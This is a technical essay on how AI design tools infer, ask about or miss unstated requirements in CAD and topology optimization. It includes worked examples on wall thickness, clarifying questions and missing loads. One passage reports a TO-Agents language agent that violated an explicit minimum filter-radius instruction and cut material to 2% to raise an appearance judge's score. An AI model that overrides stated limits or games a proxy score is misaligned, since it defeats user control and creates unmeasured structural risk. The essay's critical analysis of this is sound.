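The method in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) needs even less information. It learns from yes-or-no verdicts on individual samples, and the user sets how often the output should satisfy the constraint. This could suit a workshop whose inspector can tell a good part from a bad one but can't write down the rule, though someone would still have to supply the verdicts. *GLUE* (2025), which covers designs with several subsystems, describes labelled negative data as only "a partial remedy" for broken constraints.

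### What ten walls can show

Even on their own, approved designs contain some information about limits. Suppose a company's archive holds ten parts with walls between 2 and 6 mm thick, and a tool has to infer the thinnest wall it may use. It considers two possible minimums, 1 mm and 2 mm. For simplicity, assume that designers choose thicknesses uniformly between the minimum and 6 mm.

With a 2 mm minimum, the range is 4 mm wide, so the probability density at any thickness in it is 1/4 per millimetre. With a 1 mm minimum, the range is 5 mm wide and the density is 1/5. For ten independent parts, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

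(1/4)^10 ÷ (1/5)^10 = (5/4)^10 ≈ 9.3.

If 1 mm walls were acceptable, a fifth of all parts should have walls thinner than 2 mm, and the chance of seeing none in ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. Under a 2 mm minimum that chance is 100%, which makes the ten parts about 9.3 times more likely.

Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the probabilities the tool assigned beforehand. If it assigned both minimums equal probability, it should now give the 2 mm minimum a probability of about 90%. If earlier evidence made the 1 mm minimum nine times as likely, the two should now be about equally probable.

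The arithmetic is sound, but the tool may apply the answer to the wrong part. Suppose all ten parts were castings. Molten metal has to fill the mould before it solidifies, and in a very thin wall it may solidify too early. A part machined from a solid block doesn't have this problem, but it has other limits, such as walls that bend under the cutting tool, and these need not start at 2 mm.

The ten castings would look the same whether the machining limit was 1 mm or 2 mm, so the likelihood ratio for that limit is 1 and the castings provide no evidence about it. Ten more castings in the same range would raise the ratio for castings to about 87, and a tool that ignored the process would assign a higher probability to a rule that doesn't apply to machining.

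The uniform assumption can also fail. Designers may have chosen thick walls because the loads were high, or because the company has always done so, in which case 2 mm isn't a limit. Rejected parts could help. A single casting that the foundry refused because its wall was only 1.5 mm thick would rule out the 1 mm minimum for castings. But if the archive lists a part only as "rejected", the reason might have been a misplaced hole.

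So the tool needs a record of why each limit exists, or at least of the process used to make each part. ExpConCAD stores a situation with each lesson, but the situation describes shapes and CAD operations and has no field for casting or machining. A tool could also prompt the designer to specify which process applies.

### Guesses that change with the model

Language models also guess unstated requirements from their training alone, without an archive or memory. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable these guesses are when models explain code, give travel advice and write product descriptions. None of these tasks involves CAD, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

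The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of errors. Each test prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. Python scripts and language models then checked whether the answers met each requirement. On a sample, the language models agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

Yang and colleagues counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time without being told. This happened in 41.1% of cases. Models did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as putting a summary first. They did worst on requirements that apply only under some condition (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Many unstated requirements in mechanical design are also conditional. For example, wind matters if the camera bracket is outdoors, and a minimum wall thickness of 2 mm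 matters if the part is cast.

A model's success at meeting a requirement also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. A tool might therefore leave enough space around a bolt for one brief but not when the engineer rewords the request.

Model updates also caused problems. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. For 5.9% of unstated requirements, how often the models met them fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that readers could skim, and developers who had relied on skimmable answers would have had no warning.

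These models are old, so the exact rates have probably changed. The stronger models in the study guessed more often, so current ones may well do better. But the instability has a more lasting cause. A developer who updates a model can test the requirements in the prompt, but will easily overlook an unwritten one that the old version happened to meet.

Writing down every requirement is not a complete answer either. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%. They got better results by searching for the requirements a particular model needed to be told and leaving out those it already met. This raised accuracy by 4.8% on average over other methods and could shorten the prompts by 43%. The search requires a test for every requirement that matters, including those left out of the prompt, and has to be repeated when the model changes.

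## Asking the designer about missing dimensions

A tool that cannot reliably guess a dimension can ask the designer for it. ProCAD, a text-to-CAD system built by Yuan and colleagues, uses two agents, a clarifier and a coder. The clarifier checks the prompt for vague, conflicting or impossible dimensions. If it finds any, it asks the designer about them and rewrites the prompt to include the answers. Otherwise, it accepts the prompt unchanged. The coder then turns the prompt into a CadQuery program. Both agents are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model.

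One test prompt described a plate with four holes of radius 8, then gave the radius as 10 in the building instructions. The clarifier generated a question about which radius was right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested in the same role, generated that question too, along with a request for the user to confirm hole positions that the prompt had already given.

### The price of a question

Yuan and colleagues define the clarifier's reward as

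R = −CD(y) − λC(h)

Here *y* is the finished program, and CD(*y*) is the Chamfer distance between the shape it builds and the correct one. The history *h* holds the questions and answers, and C(*h*) is the burden they put on the designer, such as the number of rounds, the length of the text or the time taken. The weight λ sets how much shape error is worth tolerating to spare the designer one unit of that burden. If λ is zero, the clarifier should ask about anything doubtful, while a large λ favours guessing.

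The clarifier learned by imitating 6,063 examples rather than by directly optimising the goal in the formula. Some examples contained prompts it should accept, and others contained the right questions to ask and the corrected prompt.

Under this reward, asking a question lowers the score if the answer doesn't change the shape. Asking about the tolerance on a bolt hole, for example, would lower it because the reference shape has no tolerances. Even some questions about geometry would add little to the score. A bolt hole that is half a millimetre too small hardly affects the average distance, although the bolt won't fit.

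### A test with known gaps

To make ambiguous prompts, Yuan and colleagues started with complete descriptions of parts and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, either remove one or two dimensions or give them conflicting values. They kept an altered prompt only if it made the coder's result much worse, with a Chamfer distance at least ten times that of the result from the complete description. This excluded missing dimensions that the coder happened to guess correctly, as well as small errors like the tight bolt hole. The test therefore overstates how often a question is worth asking.

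GPT-5-mini also simulated the user, answering every question from the original description. Of the 2,469 test prompts, 1,000 were complete, 1,065 had missing dimensions and 404 had conflicts.

| Clarifier | Coder | Mean Chamfer distance (× 1,000) | Median Chamfer distance (× 1,000) | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% |
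| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ProCAD | 2.69 | 0.08 | 2.3% |
| ProCAD | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 4.0% |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% |

Most of the improvement in shape comes from changing the clarifier, which lowers the mean error from 3.10 to 0.85 with the same coder. Changing the coder reduces invalid outputs more than changing the clarifier does. The medians are almost equal, so the two clarifiers did about equally well on a typical prompt. The gap in the means comes from a minority of badly wrong parts. In one of these, the prompt gave a cylinder's length but not its radius, and Claude asked no questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether today's general models need a specialised clarifier.

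When ProCAD failed, it had nearly always asked too little. It fully resolved 98.2% of prompts with one faulty dimension but only 77.1% of those with two. This drop is worrying because a real brief may have many more than two gaps.

Yuan and colleagues also compared ways of asking, using Claude as the clarifier on prompts with several faults. Limiting it to one question raised the mean error from 1.87 to 4.07. Requiring a follow-up question raised the share of faults resolved only from 80% to 81%, and increased the time from about 10 seconds to 27. Sending all the questions at once therefore makes sense for dimensions, which the designer can supply in any order. It may work less well when later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, wind speed matters only if the camera bracket will hang outdoors.

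### When people wrote the prompts

In a smaller test, people replaced the simulated user. Yuan and colleagues gave annotators the full description and a picture of each of 100 parts. The annotators rewrote the descriptions to make them ambiguous and answered the clarifier's questions. CAD experts then scored the exchanges.

ProCAD's question efficiency fell from 0.97 to 0.76. This score combines the share of necessary questions that the clarifier asked with the share of its questions that were necessary, and 1 is perfect. Part of the drop occurred because the larger test included complete prompts, where accepting the prompt scores 1. But even if ProCAD got all of those right, it must have averaged about 0.94 on that test's ambiguous prompts, still well above 0.76. People evidently leave things out in ways that GPT-5-mini did not reproduce.

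Invalid outputs rose from 0.9% to 12.2%. The rate was the same when Claude was the clarifier and the coder was unchanged, so the questions probably didn't cause the increase. The coder was trained on fixed-format descriptions written by GPT-5-mini, and prompts that began as human writing may have led it to produce more invalid outputs. The sample may also be smaller than 100 outputs per system, because the four systems' invalid rates of 12.2%, 12.2%, 14.6% and 19.5% are impossible with exactly 100 outputs each but match 5, 5, 6 and 8 out of 41.

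ProCAD still produced better shapes than Claude in this test, with a mean distance of 1.28 compared with Claude's 9.72. But the annotators could read the correct dimensions from the description. A real designer may not have chosen the thickness yet, or may remember the bolt size from a previous version of the part.

Missing dimensions are also unusually easy to notice. A circle needs a radius, so a prompt that mentions a circle without one is visibly incomplete. But nothing in the geometry of a bracket shows that someone may lean on it. Yang and Wang's structural briefs test questions about loads and supports, where the geometry often doesn't reveal the missing fact.

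### When a question pays for itself

Suppose a workshop will machine the camera bracket from solid aluminium, and a wrong hole spacing means scrapping a 400 euro part. Asking for the spacing takes two euros' worth of the designer's time. If the tool's guess is right with probability *p*, guessing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 400 euros. Asking costs two euros, provided the answer is correct. So the tool should ask when

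(1 − *p*) × 400 > 2,

which means whenever *p* is below 99.5%. At 95% confidence, which sounds high, guessing costs 20 euros on average to save two. For a 20 euro plastic prototype, the threshold is only 90%.

In general, a tool should ask when the chance of a wrong guess times its cost exceeds the cost of the question. It should ask less often if designers sometimes answer incorrectly. If a wrong dimension costs 400 euros, a question costs 2 euros, and designers answer correctly only 95% of the time, asking has an expected cost of 2 + 0.05 × 400 = 22 euros. The tool should then ask only when its confidence is below 94.5%, because above that level its guess is about as good as the designer's answer.

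A wrong guess also costs more to fix the later someone notices it. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that an error in the requirements costs about 8 times as much to correct during design as it would have at the start, about 20 times as much at manufacturing and over 1,500 times as much once the system is in use. The tool can guess a plate's length and let the designer object, because a plate twice the intended length is obvious on the screen. But if the plate is 5 mm thick instead of 6 mm, the designer may not notice until it bends.

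*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this reasoning into a language agent called REVOIR. The agent lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its action. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than a penalty for asking. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked less when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards.

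Letting a model think for longer did not have the same effect. In the question-answering test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra effort to compose an answer. Neither test involved CAD or real users, but the result suggests that a better reasoning model may not ask for missing dimensions without an explicit rule.

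People only roughly follow the rule, which gives the seriousness of an error as much weight as its probability. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 participants how they would respond to a request such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. When it was unclear which cabinet was meant, participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to ask a clarifying question. Making mistakes more serious (in one scenario, breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer) added only about 4 points. This suggests that designers' own habits may be a poor guide for a tool.

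The rule works only if the tool's confidence is calibrated, meaning that guesses it makes with 99.5% confidence are wrong about once in 200 times. This is hard to establish, because even 600 such guesses without an error would barely be enough to show, at the usual 95% level of statistical confidence, that the error rate is below one in 200. ProCAD's clarifier labels a prompt as misleading or not, without estimating a probability, so a workshop could not set a stricter threshold for expensive parts.

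### Drafts, interviews and simulated users

A tool can fill in all the missing values and let the designer correct them, rather than ask about each one. *CADDesigner* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes text, a sketch or both and expands the input into a specification with every parameter filled in. The user can revise this specification as often as needed before the system writes any code.

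A draft shows the designer every value, including ones the tool would not have asked about. But the designer has to pick out the wrong numbers from a long list of plausible ones, which is harder than answering a direct question.

Fan and colleagues did not test whether designers manage this, because they ran their experiments without the user's revisions. On 200 parts, the automatic expansion raised average overlap with the reference shape (intersection over union) from 0.273 to 0.304. Adding a picture of the part to the text raised it to 0.389, so a rough sketch may help more than automatic expansion when the shape is missing. Neither helps with tolerances or manufacturing limits, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the system lacks sufficient knowledge of both.

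According to *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), human analysts most often draw out requirements by interview, but interviews take time and depend heavily on the interviewer's experience. A good interviewer uncovers tacit knowledge by asking about things the client would not mention. Researchers have tried to teach this skill through role-playing, peer review and lists of common mistakes.

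Jin and colleagues argue that experienced interviewers work through a mental checklist, moving from broad topics to details. Their agent, OntoAgent, writes this checklist out as a three-level tree. Experts supply the broad headings, and a language model fills in the levels below from past requirements. For a website, one branch runs from "interaction" to "search" to details such as filters and sorting rules. The agent starts with the branches closest to the client's first description, reorders them after each answer, and drops those the client rejects.

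In 101 simulated interviews about websites, OntoAgent uncovered up to 33% more implicit requirements than earlier methods and scored 21% higher on a measure of how early it asked the important questions. A version for mechanical design could have branches for loads, environment, assembly and manufacture. It would then ask about wind because wind was on the list, without having to detect that the brief left it out.

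The list would have to be good, however, and pruning it could hide a question that matters. After several rejections under one heading, OntoAgent asks whether it can skip the rest. A designer who has rejected salt spray, chemicals and extreme heat might agree and never reach the question about wind. Hazard analysis, a more formal search for ways a design could cause harm, belongs with the rules for safety-critical work.

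A third approach is to have language models play the future users. *Elicitron* (Cheong, Grandi and colleagues, 2024), an early version developed at Autodesk Research, generates a varied group of simulated users and has each one go through using a product, recording every action, observation and difficulty. It then interviews them, and a language model picks out latent needs, which users have but don't normally express. For the camera bracket, a simulated installer might report having nowhere to rest a spanner while standing on a ladder.

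This is an easy way to find questions but a poor source of answers, because a simulated installer has no experience handling the bracket and no information about the particular wall. Jonathan Cagan, an engineering professor who works on a related tool for drafting product requirements, makes a similar point in Carnegie Mellon University's *Using LLMs to better identify market gaps for innovation*, where he says designers "still have to do the stakeholder research".

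### Finding incomplete requirements

Shefa and colleagues tested how well general language models recognise gaps and other faults in written engineering requirements. They took 13 requirements for a small robotic mechanism from a NASA design challenge. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, agreed on which requirements had problems such as ambiguity or incompleteness. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic then judged the same requirements 100 times each.

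Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33% of the problems and raised false alarms on 11% of the items that had none. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 47% but had a false-alarm rate of 24%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 47% to the best Anthropic model, which contradicts its detailed results.) Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, found 30%. The newest models in the test date from April 2026, and the prompt included no worked examples, so a current model with a better prompt might do well.

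When checking for incomplete requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 missed a median of 50% of them and had a false-alarm rate of 9%. It found every incomplete requirement in some runs and none in others. The percentages imply that only two of the 13 requirements were incomplete, so I would treat the 50% as a rough indication.

Still, by the rule for when to ask, the misses matter more than the false alarms. Given 100 requirements, ten of them incomplete, a tool with these error rates would flag five of the ten and about eight of the 90 sound ones. At two euros per question, the 13 questions would cost 26 euros. If each of the five missed gaps led to a scrapped 400-euro part, the misses would cost 2,000 euros. At these costs, asking about all 100 requirements would be cheaper, at 200 euros, as long as the designer kept answering carefully.

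The models did better on a second set of 20 requirements, which students with no training in systems engineering had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61% of the problems in this set, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Obvious faults are easier to catch, but experienced engineers are less likely to leave them. In both sets, the models judged each requirement separately. They could flag that "the bracket shall support the camera" gives no weight, but the test did not cover requirements missing from the whole set, such as one about wind.

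## Topology optimization and the loads nobody specified

Forgetting a load such as wind is especially harmful in topology optimization, because the stated loads alone determine where the material goes. A bracket drawn by hand usually has some metal that the calculation didn't require and that may happen to resist a forgotten load, but an optimizer removes that metal.

### How the method works

The most common method, density-based topology optimization, divides the available space into small cells called finite elements. Each element *e* has a density ρ_e between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A part cut from one metal has no intermediate densities, but they let the computer change the design gradually and calculate the effect of each small change.

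The method then makes intermediate densities a bad bargain. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TO-Master*, give the usual rule:

E_e = E_min + (E_max − E_min) ρ_e^p

Here E_e is the Young's modulus (material stiffness) of element *e*, E_max is the value for solid material, and E_min is a tiny artificial value for empty space. The exponent *p* is typically 3, so a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. As a result, most elements end up nearly solid or nearly empty.

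The problem to solve is:

minimise c = FᵀU

subject to K(ρ)U = F, Σ ρ_e v_e ≤ V_f Σ v_e, and 0 ≤ ρ_e ≤ 1

F lists the forces on the nodes (the points where elements meet), and U lists the resulting displacements. The compliance *c* is the sum of each force times the displacement in its direction. K(ρ) is the stiffness matrix, which relates forces to displacements for the current densities. v_e is the volume of element *e*, and V_f is the fraction of the space that material may fill, without which the stiffest design would be a solid block.

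To improve the design, the computer needs to find out how much each element matters. The gradient gives this:

∂c/∂ρ_e = −p ρ_e^(p−1) (E_max − E_min) u_eᵀ k₀ u_e

The vector u_e holds the displacements of the element's nodes, and k₀ is the stiffness matrix of a solid element with a Young's modulus of 1. The product u_eᵀ k₀ u_e measures how much the loads deform the element. The minus sign means that adding material lowers the compliance, especially where the deformation is large. An update routine shifts material towards those elements, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

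A filter also averages each density with those of its neighbours within a radius r_min, giving closer neighbours more weight. This prevents checkerboard patterns. Combined with a step that pushes the averages back towards 0 or 1, it sets a minimum thickness. Both TO-Master and Yang and Wang's system tie the radius to the element size, so a finer mesh shortens it unless someone adjusts the setting.

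The gradient shows why a conventional optimizer infers nothing. If the stated loads don't deform an element, u_eᵀ k₀ u_e is zero and the gradient shows no benefit from adding material there, even if the structure would need it in a gale. The optimizer also doesn't account for strength, buckling or factors of safety unless someone adds them to the formulation. Lin and colleagues warn that mistakes in the setup can produce structures that look plausible but are physically wrong.

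Generative models trained on optimization results don't supply the loads an engineer leaves unspecified. In Feng, Caremel and Kawahara's *TopoStyle* (2026), a diffusion model produces the shape, but the user still has to draw or place the loads and supports. In one of three test tasks, the model's designs were on average 29–64% more flexible than the conventional result, depending on the settings, and used more material.

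### A post with one load

Suppose a steel post is 500 mm tall, fixed only at its base, and carries 10 kN downward. The allowable stress is 200 MPa, or 200 newtons per square millimetre. The post therefore needs a cross-section of

10,000 N ÷ 200 N/mm² = 50 mm²,

which is a solid bar about 8 mm in diameter. For the load as stated, this is correct.

But the post is slender and its top is free to move, so it will buckle (bow sideways and collapse) at a load of

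P = π²EI / (4L²)

With a Young's modulus *E* of 200 GPa, a length *L* of 500 mm and a second moment of area *I* of 199 mm⁴ (a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending), this comes to about 390 N, so the post would collapse at 4% of the load it was sized for.

The equation K(ρ)U = F cannot predict this because it is linear. In this model, doubling the load only doubles how much the post shortens, and no load makes it bow.

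Now remove the 10 kN and let someone push sideways on the top with 100 N, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. The moment at the base is 50,000 N·mm, and the bending stress there is

50,000 × 4 ÷ 199 ≈ 1,000 MPa,

five times the allowable value. A push of only 1% of the design load would ruin the post.

A solid post needs a diameter of about 18 mm to avoid buckling under 10 kN, which takes five times as much steel. The sideways push alone would then cause a harmless stress of 87 MPa. The two loads together could still make the post collapse, because 10 kN is almost its buckling load, so even a slight push would bend it a long way.

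A tube would need less steel because its metal is farther from the axis. But a tube and a solid bar with the same cross-sectional area shorten equally under the vertical load, so minimizing compliance under that load does not favor the tube.

### Adding the missing loads

The simplest remedy is to add the sideways push as a second load case. Lin and colleagues add up the compliances:

J = Σ F_mᵀ U_m, with K(ρ)U_m = F_m for each load case *m*

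All the load cases share one set of densities. For the 8 mm post, the vertical load contributes about 5 joules and the sideways push about 10.5, so the small push would dominate the design. Each additional case means solving the equations once more in every cycle, and because the material has to resist several loads, the structure is usually less stiff under its main one. The engineer also has to think of the push in order to include it as a load case.

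Kočvara (2013), in *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads*, automates part of the search for unspecified loads. An engineer had told him that his company always tried its loads tilted by up to 30 degrees as well as in their intended direction. Kočvara's algorithm first optimizes for the intended loads, then finds the small change in those loads that would increase the compliance most. If the increase is more than 5%, the algorithm adds the changed load as a new load case and optimizes again.

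One of his examples is the post turned on its side. For a horizontal force of 10 units, the best structure is a single horizontal bar, which has no resistance to a vertical force. The algorithm added a load case with 3 units of upward force, then one with 3 units downward, and produced a structure that could withstand both. The new structure used the same amount of material, but its compliance under the original force rose from 1.0 to 1.38. In a similar example with a plate, the worst change in the load initially multiplied the compliance by 36. Making the plate robust raised its compliance under the intended load by 16%.

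This method still needs a starting load. It changes the intended forces but not where they act, so it would find the push on top of the post but not a knock halfway up.

Engineers with a few measurements of a load can go further. Dapogny, Prando and Thibert (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization*, allow for errors in the estimated probabilities as well as in the loads. They solve

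minimise over *h* the largest value, over all *Q* in *A*, of E_Q[C(h, ξ)]

where *h* is the design, ξ the uncertain load and C(h, ξ) the compliance. E_Q is the average when the load follows the probability distribution *Q*, and *A* is the set of distributions close to the one estimated from the measurements. A larger set protects against larger errors in the estimate.

One test used a beam with a horizontal load at its free end. As the optimization allowed for more uncertainty, the beam developed diagonal bars typical of beams that carry vertical loads. The ordinary optimization took 17 minutes on a laptop, and the robust one took about 2 hours 45 minutes. For a mast with cables, exposed to wind, the times were 30 minutes and 10 hours. The robust masts looked much like the ordinary one, because the ordinary mast's three load scenarios already included wind from both sides. A well-chosen list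 of load cases can therefore provide much of the benefit of robust optimization in a fraction of the computing time.

Engineers also have to judge how much load uncertainty to assume. *Finite Strain Robust Topology Optimization Considering Multiple Uncertainties* (2025) compares designs optimized for load variations with standard deviations of 6, 8 and 10 N. The larger the assumed variation, the less the design's compliance changed with the load. But assuming too much variation is wasteful, because it gives the part protection it will never need.

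### Limits on stress, buckling and damage

A stress limit would not have saved the post, because the 8 mm bar meets it exactly under the stated load. The limit helps when a stated load concentrates stress locally, such as at an inside corner.

Stress limits are also awkward to compute. The highest stress can jump from one element to another as the design changes, which upsets methods that rely on gradients. Lin and colleagues therefore combine the stresses into one smooth measure:

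P_σ = [Σ (σ_e / σ_allow)^12]^(1/12)

Here σ_e is the stress in element *e*, with less weight if the element is nearly empty, and σ_allow is the allowable stress. The high power makes the largest stresses dominate, but the measure only approximates the maximum. If a thousand elements were all at the limit, it would be 1.78 instead of 1. TO-Master corrects for this in each cycle, using the actual maximum from the previous cycle.

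A buckling limit would catch the post's first failure. In *Human-Informed Topology Optimization* (2023), Ha and Carstensen compare two designs for a short cantilever (a beam fixed at one end), one ordinary and one optimized directly for buckling. Direct optimization raised the buckling load about fivefold and increased compliance by only 2.2%. The optimization took 420 minutes, not counting any time spent adjusting the method's many settings.

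Fail-safe design covers damage, another condition that briefs often omit. The optimizer removes one member at a time and requires the remaining structure to carry the load. Suppose four posts support the corners of a stiff square plate with a 10 kN load at its centre. Each post carries 2.5 kN. If one fails, the two adjacent posts carry 5 kN each and the opposite post carries nothing, because the load lies midway between the adjacent posts. Since any post might fail, all four need twice the cross-sectional area, even before allowing for buckling.

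The extra computation can be a much larger burden than the extra steel. A density-based design has no separate members at the start, so the optimizer has to remove patches of material instead of members. On a modest mesh of 150 by 150 elements, testing a patch centred on every element would require 22,500 extra analyses in each cycle, so practical versions have to test far fewer.

Manufacturing errors can also remove material. A bar that is 0.5 mm thick in the model may come out of the machine at 0.3 mm, or not at all. A minimum feature size rules out such bars but makes the design somewhat less stiff. When Ha and Carstensen tripled the minimum size in a standard beam problem, compliance rose from 94.6 to 102.7, or about 9%.

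A more thorough approach also considers an eroded version of the design, with every surface cut back, and a dilated version, with every surface built up. These represent parts made too thin and too thick. *Imposing minimum and maximum member size, minimum cavity size, and minimum separation* (2020) uses such versions to control the sizes of solid members and the gaps between them. In one test, however, small hinges remained in the solid material even though the gaps reached their intended minimum size. Analysing all three versions in every cycle also roughly triples the work.

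### Marking the weak spots by hand

Designers often distrust an optimized shape for reasons the formulation left out. *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which one designer found some members too thin and thickened them afterwards. Such changes can harm a design's performance because nothing recalculates the rest of the structure.

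Ha and Carstensen's method, HiTop, lets the designer intervene earlier. It runs an ordinary compliance optimization for 50 cycles, enough for the main members to become visible. The designer then draws an ellipse around a worrying region and sets a larger minimum feature size there. The optimization restarts from evenly spread material, because designs continued from the half-finished state tended to get stuck near the old layout. In the new design, the member may be thicker, merged with a neighbour or gone.

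On the short cantilever, the designer marked the member in compression. HiTop raised the buckling load factor (the multiple of the applied load at which the structure buckles) from 0.004 to 0.01 in 20 minutes, but made the design 70% more flexible than the ordinary one. Direct optimization reached 0.02 and made the design only 2.2% more flexible. Ha and Carstensen recommend the direct method for anyone with the computers and expertise to use it.

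Ha and Carstensen also used HiTop to round an inside corner of an L-shaped bracket. According to the paper's text, this reduced the peak stress by 10.8%, but the values printed with the stress plots, 1.48 and 1.11, imply a 25% reduction. In either case, the designer recognised a problem that the compliance calculation did not account for. Such corrections depend on the designer's skill. Ha and Carstensen found that choosing a helpful region was not always easy, particularly in complex designs, and a poor choice can make the structure worse.

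*HiTop 2.0* (Schiffer, Ha and Carstensen, 2023) added maximum sizes and control over the gaps between members. The 2026 version, HiTopAI, uses an image-recognition model to suggest the region to modify. On another L-shaped bracket, the model picked out the longest member. The user spent 15 seconds adjusting the ellipse and tripled the minimum size there. The buckling load rose by 39%, and the whole process took 344 seconds, compared with 329 for an ordinary optimization.

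However, the model had learned to mark the longest member, not to recognise buckling. Ha and colleagues had no records of real designers' choices, so they trained it on 76,806 designs in which a program had marked the longest member. In the bracket, that member was in compression and buckled first. The model would also mark a long member in tension, which would not buckle. Its suggestions matched the program's only loosely, with an average overlap of 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. No study with real users has yet shown whether the suggestions save time or improve designs.

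### Following a stated preference

In *TO-Agents* (May 2026), Stewart, Chen and Ahmed hand more of the process to language models. The designer describes the full problem, including every load and support, and sees a first result. The designer then makes one request about its appearance, in this case for a tree-like branching structure, and the agents work alone from there.

One agent, which uses the small vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, examines six views of the structure and changes the optimizer's settings. A different model, Gemma 3 27B, scores each design from 1 to 5 for how richly it branches. The first agent gets the scores, pictures and settings of all earlier attempts and makes four revisions in total.

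Stewart and colleagues ran this ten times each on a cantilever beam and a phone stand. In six of the ten runs on each task, at least one design satisfied the designer's request. When they withheld the pictures and the history from the agent, only one of ten phone-stand runs succeeded. The visual feedback helped, although ten runs per task is a small sample.

The judge was less reliable than the success rates suggest. Four people scored the same designs. For the phone stand, the judge gave exactly the same score as a person 32% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 40–66% of the time. For the beam, those figures were 20% and 40–46%, and the judge's agreement with people was no better than chance.

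The agent also misunderstood some of the settings. In one run it halved the Young's modulus to get thinner members. This scales the effect of every element equally, as the gradient formula shows, so the best shape stays the same. In another run it recommended filter radii of 1.0 and 0.5 despite an explicit instruction not to go below 1.5. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes, but the software should still enforce any important limit so that an agent can't override it.

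More seriously, the agent was free to change the volume fraction. In one successful phone-stand run, it cut the fraction from 15% to 2% over four revisions to get finer branches. The judge's score rose at first and fell only when too little material remained for much branching. The judge's instructions were to consider only appearance, and the loop had no stress or buckling check. Thin branches are prone to the same failure as the 8 mm post, so the preference for finer branches increased a risk that the process didn't measure.

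The only load specified for the phone stand was a downward force along its sloping face. A user who taps the screen also pushes the phone backwards, and a phone on a slope tends to slide off. The optimization problem included neither effect. Stewart and colleagues wrote a fixed rule to prevent the sliding, which adds a lip to the front edge of every finished stand.

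## A test of language agents on fifty structural design briefs

Stewart, Chen and Ahmed had the designer state every load and support, so their agents did not have to infer any. Yang and Wang's AgenticTO system leaves that job to a language agent, which reads a written brief, fills in a complete specification and sends it to a topology-optimization solver. The system separately records the problem the agent proposed, the checks on whether that problem makes mechanical sense, and the accuracy of the solution.

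### Three records for one design

The first record, the specification, uses simple shapes such as faces, boxes and cylinders to locate each support, load, and solid or empty region. The shapes' coordinates still mark the same places when the mesh changes. An engineer can read the specification and compare it with what they wanted, but it doesn't show on its own that a 400-newton load should have been 600 newtons.

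The second record holds the results of 13 fixed rules, which take milliseconds to run. Some rules block the solver, for instance if a support touches no part of the mesh, the body is free to slide or turn, a region is marked both solid and empty, or a load lies entirely inside an empty region. Others only give a warning, such as when the mesh is too coarse for the smallest feature requested. The rules can detect contradictions within a specification, but they cannot check it against anything else. They also miss some mechanical faults, such as a load half inside an empty region or a solid pad connected to nothing.

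The third record is a certificate that the solver issues with its result. It requires that the design has stopped changing, that the forces balance to within one part in 100,000, that the fraction of material used is within 0.001 of the target, and that the solid and empty regions are as specified. Two other conditions concern the graphics card's memory. The certificate doesn't cover stress, buckling, fatigue or manufacturing.

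The certificate exposes some badly posed problems. When Yang and Wang switched off the rules, the two briefs whose supports left the part free to move failed in the solver and got no certificate. But the certificate misses contradictions that still have a numerical solution, so the valve bracket with a load in empty space passed. Yang and Wang later found that measuring the strain energy in cells that were supposed to be empty would have revealed the fault. Those cells held nearly all the strain energy in the bracket, but less than three parts in 100 million in nine valid problems. They have not added this check to the certificate because one bad case is too few to set a threshold.

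### The briefs and the stored answers

Half of the fifty briefs describe parts such as brackets and mounts, and half are modelled on standard test problems. Forty are fully stated, seven lack a fact that changes the design, and three have no solution. Each has a single load case.

Even the incomplete briefs are far more precise than "design a wall bracket for a 5 kg camera". Nearly all give coordinates, a material fraction and a mesh size, and the incomplete ones leave out only one or two facts. A brief for a sensor arm gives the camera's weight but not how the arm attaches or which way is down. One for a pump bracket gives the pump's footprint, followed only by the instruction "Design it for the pump." Another requires room for a connector plug "at the front" but doesn't specify which face that is or how large the plug is.

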